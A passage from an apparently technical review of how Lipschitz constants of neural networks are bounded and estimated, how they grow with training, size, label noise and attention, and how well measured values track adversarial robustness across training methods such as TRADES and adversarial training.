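If m = 1.4, g = 2 and C = 4, this radius is about 0.47. One pass through the network gives g exactly, so only C needs a bound, but that bound is also computed layer by layer and can be loose. ReLU networks have no such C, because their gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off.

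### Searching for steep points

The gradient norm at any input is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the simplest estimate is the largest gradient norm over many inputs. The change in output between any two inputs, divided by the distance between them, is also a lower bound. For example, if an adversarial attack shrinks the margin by 1.4 with a perturbation of length 0.1, the margin's Lipschitz constant is at least 14.

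Lower bounds help check upper bounds, because when the two are close, both must be close to the true constant. When they are far apart, either could be loose, since a search can easily miss the steepest point. For the ten-layer network in Scaman and Virmaux's experiment, a grid search found a slope of 17.1. The steepest slope at any point in the dataset was only 10.0, and simulated annealing, a random search that becomes less random as it runs, found only 5.8. The grid search was practical because this network had only two inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, which is far too many for a grid.

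Searching for large gradient norms is especially hard in ReLU networks. The gradient is constant within each linear piece, so its norm doesn't indicate which direction leads to a steeper piece. For twice-differentiable networks, Luo and colleagues use a standard optimiser to search for inputs with larger gradient norms.

Software can also compute slopes that a function doesn't have. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. The deep learning library PyTorch treats ReLU's slope at 0 as 0, so it computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis proved that this kind of error is impossible for almost all choices of weights, so it is rarely a problem in practice.

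### CLEVER and gradient masking

Since the largest sampled gradient is usually too small, one can try to estimate how much larger the true maximum is. CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) does this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that predicts things like the worst flood in a century from records of smaller ones. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, describe the method they had proposed earlier:

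1. Choose a rival class and a ball of radius R around the image.
2. Pick random points in the ball and compute the norm of the margin's gradient at each.
3. Sort the points into batches and keep the largest norm from each batch.
4. Fit a reversed Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to these maxima. That limit is the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
5. Divide the margin by the estimate. The score is the result or R, whichever is smaller.

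The score estimates the radius within which no attack can succeed. It needs only gradients, so it works on large ImageNet networks, for which LipSDP and LipMIP are far too slow. But it is not a certificate, because its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant can be too low. In Jordan and Dimakis's test on handwritten digits, the estimate was 37% below the true constant, and dividing a margin by an estimate that low makes the radius 59% too large.

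In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) showed that CLEVER can fail much more badly than this. Gradient masking is anything that makes a network's gradients useless to an attacker without making the network robust. His example takes an easily fooled network and adds a step that rounds each pixel value of the input up to the nearest of 255 levels. The rounded picture looks the same, and the network is about as easy to fool as before. But rounding is a staircase function, flat except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER therefore samples only zero gradients, estimates a Lipschitz constant of 0 and gives the network the highest possible score.

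A staircase function has no finite Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is meant only for functions that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the constant finite but very large. If the ramps are narrow enough, random points will almost never land on one. He added that rounding errors can have the same effect, for example when a sigmoid neuron's output is so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a good score may mean either that the network is robust or that the method has failed.

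Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is a tool for a network's designers, who know about any rounding step and can work around it. The network still receives rounded pixels, but CLEVER computes the gradient as if the rounding step left its input unchanged. Attackers use the same method against masked networks. CLEVER also takes gradients of the logits, which avoids the saturated functions that turn logits into probabilities, and its random sampling tends to reach beyond any small region where gradients are masked.

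They tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with a 121-layer network, using the second most likely class as the rival. The average ℓ2 score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with colours reduced to 3 bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so masking no longer raised the score. An attack on the same images needed an average change of 0.206, which is consistent with the scores. A score above the attack's distance would have proved the estimate wrong, but a score below it could still be too high, because a better attack might need a smaller change.

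The reply solves the problem for masking that the user knows about, but Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER could give reasonable estimates in that case. He was worried about masking that nobody has noticed, and the reply gives no way to detect it. It also doesn't answer his more basic objection that an estimate of a lower bound on the safe radius is not itself a lower bound. CLEVER can help compare networks that are too large for other methods, but a high score doesn't rule out an attack.

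### Which method for which network?

| Method | Upper or lower bound | Global or local | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product of norms | upper, if power iteration has converged | global | any size |
| LipLT | upper | global | CIFAR-10 networks; needs only matrix norms |
| SeqLip, trying every pattern | upper | global | layers of up to about 20 neurons |
| SeqLip, greedy search | neither guaranteed | global | AlexNet |
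| LipSDP-Layer and LipSDP-Neuron | upper | global | small networks; cost grows with the cube of the number of neurons |
| Chordal-LipSDP | upper, as tight as LipSDP | global | deeper networks than LipSDP |
| Bound propagation (FastLip) | upper | local | very fast, but loose on large regions |
| LipLP | upper | local | under a second for 60 neurons; loose on large regions |
| LipMIP | exact | local | tested on 60 to 70 hidden neurons |
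| Largest sampled gradient | lower | either | any size |
| CLEVER | neither guaranteed | local | ImageNet networks |

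## How large are the Lipschitz constants of trained networks, and why?

Nobody knows the exact Lipschitz constant of an image classifier of practical size. Small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 have slopes of roughly 100 to 750 at their steepest training images. For deep networks, the proven upper bounds can be dozens of orders of magnitude higher than any slope found. Training raises the constant a great deal, by an amount that depends on the loss function, the size of the network and the noise in the labels.

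### Slopes before and after training

In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) computed lower and upper bounds on the ℓ2 Lipschitz constants of many networks. The lower bound is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over the training examples. The upper bound is the product of the layers' norms.

Their toy example has 45 points in a square, drawn from three overlapping classes. They trained a small ReLU network until it classified all 45 correctly. The lower bound was then 135.8 and the upper bound 389.1. Because the network has only two inputs, they could measure its slope at a million points across the square, and the steepest slope they found was 144.2. The lower bound was about 6% below that value, and the upper bound was 2.7 times that value.

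They tracked the constant during training on MNIST1D, a dataset of 4,000 training examples with 40 numbers each. In a network with 256 hidden neurons, the lower bound grew 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold. In one with 65,536 hidden neurons, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound only 10-fold, so the ratio of the upper bound to the lower fell to a quarter of its initial value. In one run of the smaller network, the steepest slope at a training example rose from 0.37 to 24.2 over training. After the first few thousand passes through the data, this slope grew roughly as the square root of training time.

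For ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, the upper and lower bounds are about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The upper bound is around 10²⁷ even before training, because it multiplies so many layer norms. It grew roughly twentyfold over the last third of training, according to the trend Khromov and Singh fitted, while the steepest slope at 200,000 training images grew by about a fifth. An increase in the product of norms can therefore greatly exaggerate how much steeper a network has become.

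### How far can one trust the lower bound?

Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is close to what they call the effective Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope on realistic inputs and in their neighbourhood. They tested this by looking for steeper points in several places:

- For MNIST1D, they added the test examples and a million mixtures of pairs of examples. The steepest slope stayed much closer to the lower bound than to the upper one.
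- For an 18-layer ImageNet network, they took the 1,000 images with the largest slopes and averaged every pair of them. The slopes at these blended images were larger overall, but by less than a factor of 2.
- Adding random noise to MNIST1D examples made little difference.
- For CIFAR-10, they moved the training images with a PGD attack of ℓ2 radius 0.5 and measured the slopes again.

The last test used convolutional networks of different widths:

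| Width | Parameters | Steepest slope at training images | Steepest slope at attacked images | Largest change in logits per unit of attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 | 140 | 118 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 634 | 658 | 507 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 756 | 739 | 601 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 172 | 173 | 141 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 124 | 129 | 103 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 106 | 102 | 87 |

The attacked images never raised the lower bound by more than about 5%, and for three of the six networks they gave a smaller value. But PGD maximizes the loss rather than the slope, so it may miss the steepest points in its search region.

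In the toy example, the network is steepest near its decision boundary. Khromov and Singh suggest that the lower bound works for real networks because their boundaries run close to the training images, as adversarial examples show. If that is the reason, the lower bound should be least reliable for robust networks, whose boundaries lie further from the images. Hein and Andriushchenko's ideal classifier, which is flat around every image and steep only between classes, would have a lower bound of almost zero even if its true constant were large.

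These tests make it plausible that ordinary networks are not far steeper near typical images than the lower bound indicates. But they can't rule out a narrow steep region that no sample hit, like the ramps in Goodfellow's example or the distant step in Liang and Huang's proof, so a certificate can't use the lower bound.

The lower bound limits what a global certificate could achieve. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the network of width 40 has a constant of at least 106, so the general formula certifies a prediction at radius 36/255 only if its margin exceeds 21, however tightly the global constant is computed.

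### Networks with random weights

Training starts from random weights, so one might suspect that networks are steep from the start. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues worked out how steep in *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025). They studied networks with one output, no biases and a variant of the common He initialisation, which scales the random weights so that each hidden layer preserves the length of its input on average. For d inputs and h hidden layers, the Lipschitz constants are, up to a fixed factor and with high probability,

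√d · √(1 + ln h) in ℓ2, and d · √(1 + ln h) in ℓ∞

For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. Going from one hidden layer to 100 multiplies the constant by only 2.4. But each square weight matrix in such a network has a spectral norm of about 2.8, so the product of the norms nearly triples with every extra layer. The same kind of exponential growth makes the upper bound for an untrained ResNet-50 so large.

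Dirksen and colleagues also show that, in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the gradient at any fixed input is within a factor of about √(1 + ln h) of the global constant. Before training, sampling a few gradients therefore gives a close estimate of the global constant. Their proof requires layers with at least on the order of d · h⁶ neurons, which is about three billion per layer for CIFAR-10 images and ten hidden layers. With non-zero biases, the known upper bounds are somewhat larger, growing with the square root of the depth instead of its logarithm.

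An untrained network of this kind is already fragile. Its output is typically about as large as the length of the image, which is 28 for an image whose 3,072 values are all 0.5. If the slope of 55 stayed the same, a change of about 0.5 in ℓ2 length would be enough to flip the output's sign, as would an ℓ∞ change of two or three brightness steps per value. Adversarial examples therefore don't depend on anything a network learns, although Khromov and Singh's measurements show that training makes networks much steeper still.

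### Cross-entropy and growing logits

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy, a loss that is never exactly zero. Béthune and colleagues prove in *Pay attention to your loss* that if training drives the cross-entropy on a fixed training set towards zero, the network's Lipschitz constant must go to infinity. The argument is short for a classifier with one output f(x) and labels y of +1 and −1, where the loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))):

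1. If the average loss over the training set goes to zero, so does the loss on every example, because no loss is negative.
2. The loss on an example goes to zero only if y·f(x) goes to infinity. The output therefore goes to +∞ on one class and −∞ on the other.
3. Two examples from different classes are a fixed distance D apart. The difference between their outputs, divided by D, is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and it goes to infinity.

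If the Lipschitz constant of a fixed-depth network grows without limit, the norm of at least one weight matrix must too, because the product of the layers' norms is at least as large as the constant.

The simplest case has two training points, x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1, and the model f(x) = Wx. Any positive W classifies both points correctly. The loss is 0.31 for W = 1, 0.007 for W = 5 and 0.00005 for W = 10, so training can always lower it by increasing W. The Lipschitz constant is W, so it grows with the output. The decision boundary stays at 0, so an attacker always has to move a training point by 1 to change its predicted label. This growth only rescales the logits and doesn't make the classifier less robust.

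Real networks show some of this growth. When Béthune and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST, the spectral norm of its weights increased fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while its accuracy on new digits stayed at about 99%. The constant doesn't reach infinity, because the gradients of the loss shrink as the logits grow and eventually fall below the computer's precision.

Cross-entropy can't explain most of the steepness, though. The theorem describes a limit, and at any realistic loss the constant it requires is small. To bring the loss on two images from different classes down to 0.001, their outputs must be about +6.9 and −6.9. If the images are 4.58 apart, which is less than the distance from most CIFAR-10 images to the nearest image of another class, this takes a slope of only 3. Lowering the loss another thousandfold would only double the slope. The networks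 in Khromov and Singh's table have slopes of 100 or more.

Khromov and Singh also saw the constant grow during training with squared error, a loss that reaches zero at finite outputs. They tracked slopes but not margins, so we can't tell from their growth factors how much of the increase comes from larger logits and how much from a boundary that moved closer to the data.

### Network size and label noise

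As the CIFAR-10 networks in the table above get wider, the steepest slope rises from 148 to 756 and then falls to 106. The peak is close to the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a network can fit all its training labels. With 50,000 training images, the threshold is roughly 50,000 parameters.

The error on new images often follows the same curve, which researchers call double descent. A common explanation is that a network at the threshold can fit the training data in very few ways, so its output may have to change sharply between examples. A larger network can fit the same labels in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother one. Khromov and Singh found the same rise and fall in the average slope, the steepest slope and the product of norms for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

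*On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman, 2023) found that the "empirical Lipschitz constant" peaked near the interpolation threshold in convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers. This quantity is a root-mean-square average of the slopes at the training images, so it measures typical steepness and can be far below the true constant. The product of norms also peaked near the threshold in the convolutional networks and ResNets.

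They suggest that training might favour smooth networks because stochastic gradient descent (training on small random batches) keeps changing the weights slightly and tends to settle where such changes have little effect. Changing an input x by δ changes the first layer's output by W₁δ, and a change in the weights W₁ of size ‖W₁δ‖/‖x‖ can have exactly the same effect. So if small changes in the weights barely affect the network's output, small changes in the input can't affect it much either, unless the first layer's norm is large. Gamba and colleagues prove the inequality that links the two sensitivities, and observe that the loss is most sharply curved in the weights near the same threshold. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove that the curvature causes the steepness.

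Label noise also affects the constant. Khromov and Singh shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained networks of many widths on each version. At first, more noise raised a network's constant, because the network had to give similar images different labels. Once there was too much noise for the network to memorise, its constant fell again. In the extreme case, a network that can learn nothing from random labels does best to give every image the same output, which makes its constant 0. Wider networks could memorise more noise before their constants fell, and the widest ones fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did.

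A low constant after training can therefore mean either that the network had enough capacity to fit the data smoothly or that it failed to fit the data.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes far more parameters than just fitting them. Suppose there are n training examples with d input values each, and the model has p parameters. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

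- The model's output depends smoothly on its parameters, and no parameter is larger than some polynomial in n and d.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. This means that any function with a modest slope is nearly constant on almost all inputs. If its Lipschitz constant is L, it differs from its average by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for a constant c. Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy this, if they are scaled to a length of about 1.
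- The labels are noisy, so even the best possible prediction has an average squared error of σ² > 0.

Then, with high probability, any model f of this kind whose average squared error on the training set is at most σ² − γ satisfies

Lipschitz constant of f ≥ (γ/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to constant and logarithmic factors. An error below σ² means that the model has memorised some of the noise.

The proof is easiest to follow for random labels of +1 and −1 that the model fits exactly:

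1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry it is nearly constant, so it can't often be near both +1 and −1. It outputs at least one of these labels with probability no higher than about e^(−d/L²).
2. Both labels appear many times among the n examples, so the function fits all of them with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent only about e^p functions that differ noticeably, leaving out logarithmic factors. The chance that any of them fits the data is at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

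For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, nd is about 154 million. The formula gives a constant of order 10 for a model with 1.54 million parameters and of order 1 for one with 154 million. Bubeck and Sellke also show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough for a constant of order 1, because a model can store every training example with its label and add up small smooth bumps, one around each example.

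The law describes how the constant must scale, but the minimum values it guarantees are low. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants. For Gaussian inputs, its lower bound for the model with 1.54 million parameters is below 0.01, while the formula without constants gives 10. So the law doesn't explain the slopes of 100 or more that Khromov and Singh measured. Their CIFAR-10 networks became smoother as they grew, with the measured slope falling from 756 at 38,870 parameters to 106 at 609,080. This doesn't test the law, because the law only sets a minimum and requires noisy labels.

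Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with real networks, though they call the comparison highly speculative. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 images, and if its digits vary in 15 to 150 independent ways, nd is between 1 and 10 million. The law fits these results better than the classical rule of one parameter per example. For ImageNet, the same reasoning suggests that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had at most about a billion.

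The comparison is rough. The number of independent ways in which digits vary and the noise level are both guesses. The law concerns slopes in ℓ2 and errors on training data, while the experiments measured accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attack. The law also applies only to models that fit noise, so it does not apply if training stops before that happens.

Having enough parameters does not make a model smooth either. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues that random-feature models, in which only the last layer is trained, stay non-robust no matter how large they are.

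Later proofs relax the assumptions. The law began as a conjecture about two-layer networks with weights of any size, and Peter reports that Shmalo proved that case, up to a logarithmic factor, in July 2026. Peter's theorem covers inputs with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows, but it gives the full-strength law only if a measure of the model's complexity, which is somewhat larger than p, is at most 61n. For much more complex models, the guarantee can be weaker, and for some distributions this weakening is unavoidable.

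*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption for inputs in a bounded region and proves a bound of order √(n/p), without the factor of √d. A second bound, of order n^(1/d), holds for models of any size, but n^(1/d) is 1.004 for n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so this bound hardly depends on the amount of data.

### From the law to robustness on new data

A smooth fit to the training set need not be robust on new inputs, and Bubeck and Sellke called the connection a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take it up for squared error. Let ε be the perturbation radius in ℓ2, L the model's Lipschitz constant and E its average squared error on unaltered training examples. An attacker can move each output by at most Lε, so the average error on attacked training examples is at most (√E + Lε)². On new data, the error is at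 least σ², because nobody can predict the noise. The gap between robust test error and robust training error is therefore at least

σ² − (√E + Lε)²

Suppose σ² = 0.04, E = 0.01 and Lε = 0.05. The error under attack is then at most 0.0225 on the training set but at least 0.04 on new data. This guaranteed gap is larger for smoother models, because an attack changes their predictions less and so they stay closer to the training labels, including the noise. A smooth model that has memorised noise will therefore look more robust on its training set than it is on new data. If Lε is 0.1 or more in this example, the formula does not guarantee a gap.

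More and colleagues then combine this gap with a measure of how many different functions have a given Lipschitz constant to get a lower bound on the constant of order n^(1/d), as in the earlier work. When they restrict the analysis to functions with small error, the bound also depends on the perturbation radius. Their results link the two subjects formally, but a bound of order n^(1/d) is not very informative for images. The bound also doesn't include the number of parameters, so it doesn't establish whether larger networks are more robust on new data.

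### Transformers

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or patches of an image, and represents each one as a vector. In an attention layer, each token's output is a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. To get the weights, the layer computes a score for each pair of tokens, and the softmax function turns each token's scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. In the standard design, a score is a product of the two tokens' vectors.

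Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. A small example shows why. Let the tokens be three numbers, t, a and −a, and let all the weight matrices equal 1. The scores for the first token are t², ta and −ta, so its output is

(t·e^(t²) + a·e^(ta) − a·e^(−ta)) / (e^(t²) + e^(ta) + e^(−ta))

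At t = 0, all three weights are 1/3 and the output is 0. The output's slope with respect to t is (1 + 2a²)/3, which is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100. The slope grows with the square of the other tokens' size because those tokens affect both the values the layer averages and how fast the weights shift.

Pixel values are bounded, so a vision transformer normally has a finite Lipschitz constant over valid images. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) proved in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that for bounded tokens, the constant of an attention layer grows at most with the square root of the number of tokens. The constant does grow that fast for sequences of reasonable length, so making a sequence four times as long can double it. For extremely long sequences, they give a different bound that doesn't depend on the length.

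Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bound the slope at a particular input and show that it depends on how a token spreads its attention. Let p₁ and p₂ be the largest and second-largest weights. One factor in their bound is at most

p₁ · (1 − p₁ + p₂)

This reaches its maximum of 0.5 when two tokens share all the attention equally, so attention is most sensitive in that case. The value is about 0.02 if one token has 99% of the weight and another has 1%, and 0.01 if 100 tokens have equal weights. Yudin and colleagues turned this into a training penalty called JaSMin, which lowered the slopes of whole networks and improved their results under attack on CIFAR and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Their bound describes the slope at one input, so a certificate would still need a limit on how far the slope can rise nearby.

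Others change the attention layer. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product in the attention score with a negative squared distance, which gives a finite constant even for unbounded inputs. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, the bound for this design gets worse as sequences get longer. A later design, LipsFormer, uses a scaled cosine similarity for the scores. It also replaces layer normalisation, which rescales each token and can become arbitrarily steep when a token's values are nearly equal.

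These designs make a finite bound possible but don't keep it small during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited the norms of the weight matrices throughout training, in some versions by shrinking any singular value above a chosen maximum after each step. The method works best with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum norm. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. On internet text, the results for transformers with 145 million parameters were much worse:

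| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy on new text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | none | 39.4% |
| Tight limit | below 10 | 21.2% |
| Loose limit | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.4% |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to certify any useful robustness. It combines the worst case of every layer, which the network probably never approaches. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the network's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the network operates far from the worst case. However, small activations don't bound the network's slope, so its true Lipschitz constant remains unknown.

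The robustness test used two versions of a plain fully connected CIFAR-10 network instead of a transformer. One had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, and the other, trained with a different optimiser and ordinary weight decay, had a bound of 7,619. Both had a clean accuracy of about 45%. On 2,000 test images, the version with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the ℓ2 attacks got stronger. Rescaling the logits can't explain this difference. But this is a single pair of networks with low accuracy, and the change of optimiser may have contributed.

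## Do measured Lipschitz values track robust accuracy across training methods?

Measured Lipschitz values partly track robust accuracy. Networks with ordinary training have much higher values near test images than adversarially trained ones, and are much easier to fool. But among adversarially trained networks, the one with the lower value is often not the more robust one. The most direct evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who compared ten training methods in a paper on the distances between image classes.

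### Ten ways to train the same network

For CIFAR-10, they used one architecture, a 40-layer wide residual network, with six training methods:

- Natural training is ordinary training, with no defence.
- Gradient regularization (GR) adds a penalty on the squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the image.
- Locally linear regularization (LLR) penalises the loss for being steep or curved near the image.
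- Adversarial training (AT) is Mądry and colleagues' method, which trains on perturbed images only.
- Robust self-training (RST) adds the loss on the original image to λ times the loss on a perturbed one. The original method also uses unlabelled images, but Yang and colleagues left these out.
- TRADES, from 2019, adds β times the largest difference between the network's predictions for the image and for a perturbed copy. A larger β pushes the network harder towards smoothness.

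They tried three values each of λ and β, which gives ten settings in total. For every trained network f, they then estimated the average over test images x of

the largest ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞ for any x′ within ε of x

The ℓ1 norm in the numerator adds up the absolute changes in all ten outputs. They searched for x′ with ten steps of gradient ascent, so the result is an average of lower bounds on local constants. They measured robust accuracy with ten steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 (about 8/255).

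| Training method | Local constant | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | 425.7 | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| LLR | 94.7 | 91.4% | 22.1% |
| GR | 28.5 | 80.7% | 21.3% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 85.0% | 43.7% |
| AT | 26.2 | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| RST, λ = 2 | 23.8 | 83.9% | 41.8% |
| RST, λ = 1 | 23.2 | 84.6% | 40.9% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.4 | 85.6% | 46.6% |
| RST, λ = 0.5 | 20.7 | 85.1% | 39.6% |
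| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 84.5% | 48.6% |

The naturally trained network has a measured Lipschitz constant 15 to 33 times as large as those of the seven networks trained on perturbed images (AT, RST and TRADES), and it misclassifies every test image under attack. The network with the lowest constant, TRADES with β = 6, is also the most robust, so the constant seems to track robustness so far.

But GR and TRADES with β = 1 have almost the same constant, and TRADES has twice the robust accuracy. LLR's constant is more than three times as large as GR's, and LLR is slightly more robust. Among the seven adversarially trained networks, RST with λ = 0.5 has the second-lowest constant and the lowest robust accuracy.

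With a constant of 28, the ten outputs can change by a total of about 0.9 within the attack radius. Whether this is enough to flip a prediction depends on the margin, which Yang and colleagues don't report. Smaller margins could explain why GR does much worse than TRADES at the same constant. Poor generalization can't explain the gap, because it also appears on the training images, where GR reaches only about 25% under attack and TRADES with β = 1 reaches 88%.

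### Rank correlations

Yang and colleagues describe local smoothness as "mostly correlated" with robust accuracy but give no coefficient. The coefficients below are Spearman rank correlations newly calculated from their published figures. A value of 1 means that ranking the networks from lowest to highest Lipschitz constant also ranks them from most to least robust. A value of −1 means the exact reverse, and 0 means no relation.

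| Dataset | All ten settings | Seven adversarially trained settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, small network | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| MNIST, larger network | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| SVHN | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.76 | 0.39 |

(The SVHN row uses a stronger attack, because the paper gives all ten settings only for that one. Using it for the other datasets changes just one number, from 0.69 to 0.70.)

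The correlation is lower in every row when the natural, GR and LLR networks are excluded. On CIFAR-10 it almost disappears, so most of the 0.69 correlation comes from the difference between networks trained on perturbed images and those that weren't.

These samples are very small. With seven networks, a coefficient has to reach about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only the coefficient for the larger MNIST network does. The seven settings also include three versions of RST and three of TRADES, and each result comes from a single training run. The CIFAR-10 figure of 0.11 therefore shows no clear relation in these seven networks, but it doesn't rule one out among adversarially trained networks in general.

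The negative value for the small MNIST network comes largely from TRADES with β = 6, which has a much lower constant than AT (2.87 against 8.84) but also lower robust accuracy (93.7% against 97.2%). The smoothness term was too strong for the network's size, and the network correctly classified only 97.5% of its training digits. With the same β, the larger network has both the lowest constant of its group (1.36) and the highest robust accuracy (98.7%).

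On Restricted ImageNet, GR has a Lipschitz constant of 887 and a robust accuracy of 62.1%. TRADES with β = 1 has a constant more than twice as large, at 2,145, but its robust accuracy is higher, at 79.9%.

### Changing one thing at a time

Comparisons between methods mix up many differences. Yang and colleagues also retrained some of their networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to improve performance on new data. Here the method and the architecture stay the same:

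| Dataset and method | Constant without dropout | With dropout | Accuracy under PGD without dropout | With dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, AT | 26.2 | 31.6 | 43.5% | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10, RST, λ = 2 | 23.8 | 34.5 | 41.8% | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 3 | 22.4 | 14.7 | 46.6% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 8.1 | 48.6% | 52.3% |
| SVHN, AT | 16.5 | 11.7 | 54.2% | 57.9% |
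| SVHN, RST, λ = 2 | 23.2 | 17.6 | 51.4% | 55.2% |
| SVHN, TRADES, β = 3 | 10.2 | 5.0 | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| SVHN, TRADES, β = 6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 58.1% | 63.2% |

In all eight cases, robust accuracy and the Lipschitz constant moved in opposite directions. This is better evidence for a link than the comparison between methods, although the size of one change is a poor predictor of the size of the other. For RST on CIFAR-10, the constant rose by almost half, but robust accuracy dropped by only 1.5 points.

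The results differ without data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images. An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness* (2020), includes CIFAR-10 results without it. Of the four adversarially trained networks, AT had the lowest constant, 16.9, and the lowest robust accuracy, 33.1%, while TRADES with β = 1 had the highest of both, 30.8 and 38.1%. Adding augmentation raised the AT network's constant to 26.2 and its robust accuracy by ten percentage points.

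The earlier version concluded that a small constant "correlates well" with both robust and clean accuracy. The final version is more cautious, noting that robustness gains diminish as the constant falls and that raising β sometimes lowers clean accuracy while the constant keeps falling.

### Problems with the comparison

Yang and colleagues don't say outright whether they measured logits or probabilities, but they almost certainly measured logits. Two lists of probabilities differ by at most 2 in ℓ1, so even over a distance of 0.001, a single search step on Restricted ImageNet, the ratio of output change to input distance can't exceed 2,000. The naturally trained network's average ratio on that dataset is 32,229.

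If so, every constant in the tables depends on the size of the logits, and the experiment does not control for this. TRADES can lower its smoothness term by shrinking the logits, because this brings all the predicted probabilities closer together.

Logit sizes differ between ordinary and robust networks. Croce and colleagues looked for the temperature that best matches each RobustBench model's confidence to its accuracy. For most of the ℓ∞-robust models, this temperature was below 1, meaning their logits were too small for how often they were right. The ordinary network was overconfident, so its logits were too large. Some of the gap between the constants of 426 and 26 may therefore reflect a difference in logit scale, though nobody has measured how much for these networks.

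Another problem is that the attack, ten-step PGD, is weak by current standards. Yang and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, but they repeated their tests with a multi-targeted attack, which tries each wrong class in turn for 20 steps. It usually lowered robust accuracy by one to five points, but LLR's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 22.1% to 14.6%, below GR's.

The attack and the Lipschitz estimate can also fail together, because both follow the network's gradients to find a direction in which the output changes a lot. If a network masks its gradients, as in Goodfellow's criticism of CLEVER, the estimated constant is low and the attack finds few adversarial examples. The network looks smooth and robust when it may be neither. The earlier version of the paper acknowledges an "inherent similarity" between the two calculations. It adds that this partly explains why TRADES works, since a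 network trained to change little in its steepest direction is harder to fool.

Finally, the constants are averages over images, so networks with the same average can differ in robust accuracy. Suppose every image has a margin of 1 and the attack radius is 0.031. One network has a local constant of 10 at nine images and 1,000 at the tenth, so its average is 109. Its outputs can change by at most 0.31 in total at each of the first nine images, so those images are safe and its robust accuracy is at least 90%. Another network has a constant of 109 at all ten images. Its outputs could change by up to 3.4 in total at each, so its robust accuracy might be zero.

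A maximum would have the opposite fault, because a single image where the network is steep would determine it. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) uses the average and the maximum gradient norm as separate measures of robustness. The outcome for each image depends on its margin relative to its local constant, and neither measure preserves that comparison.

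### Larger comparisons

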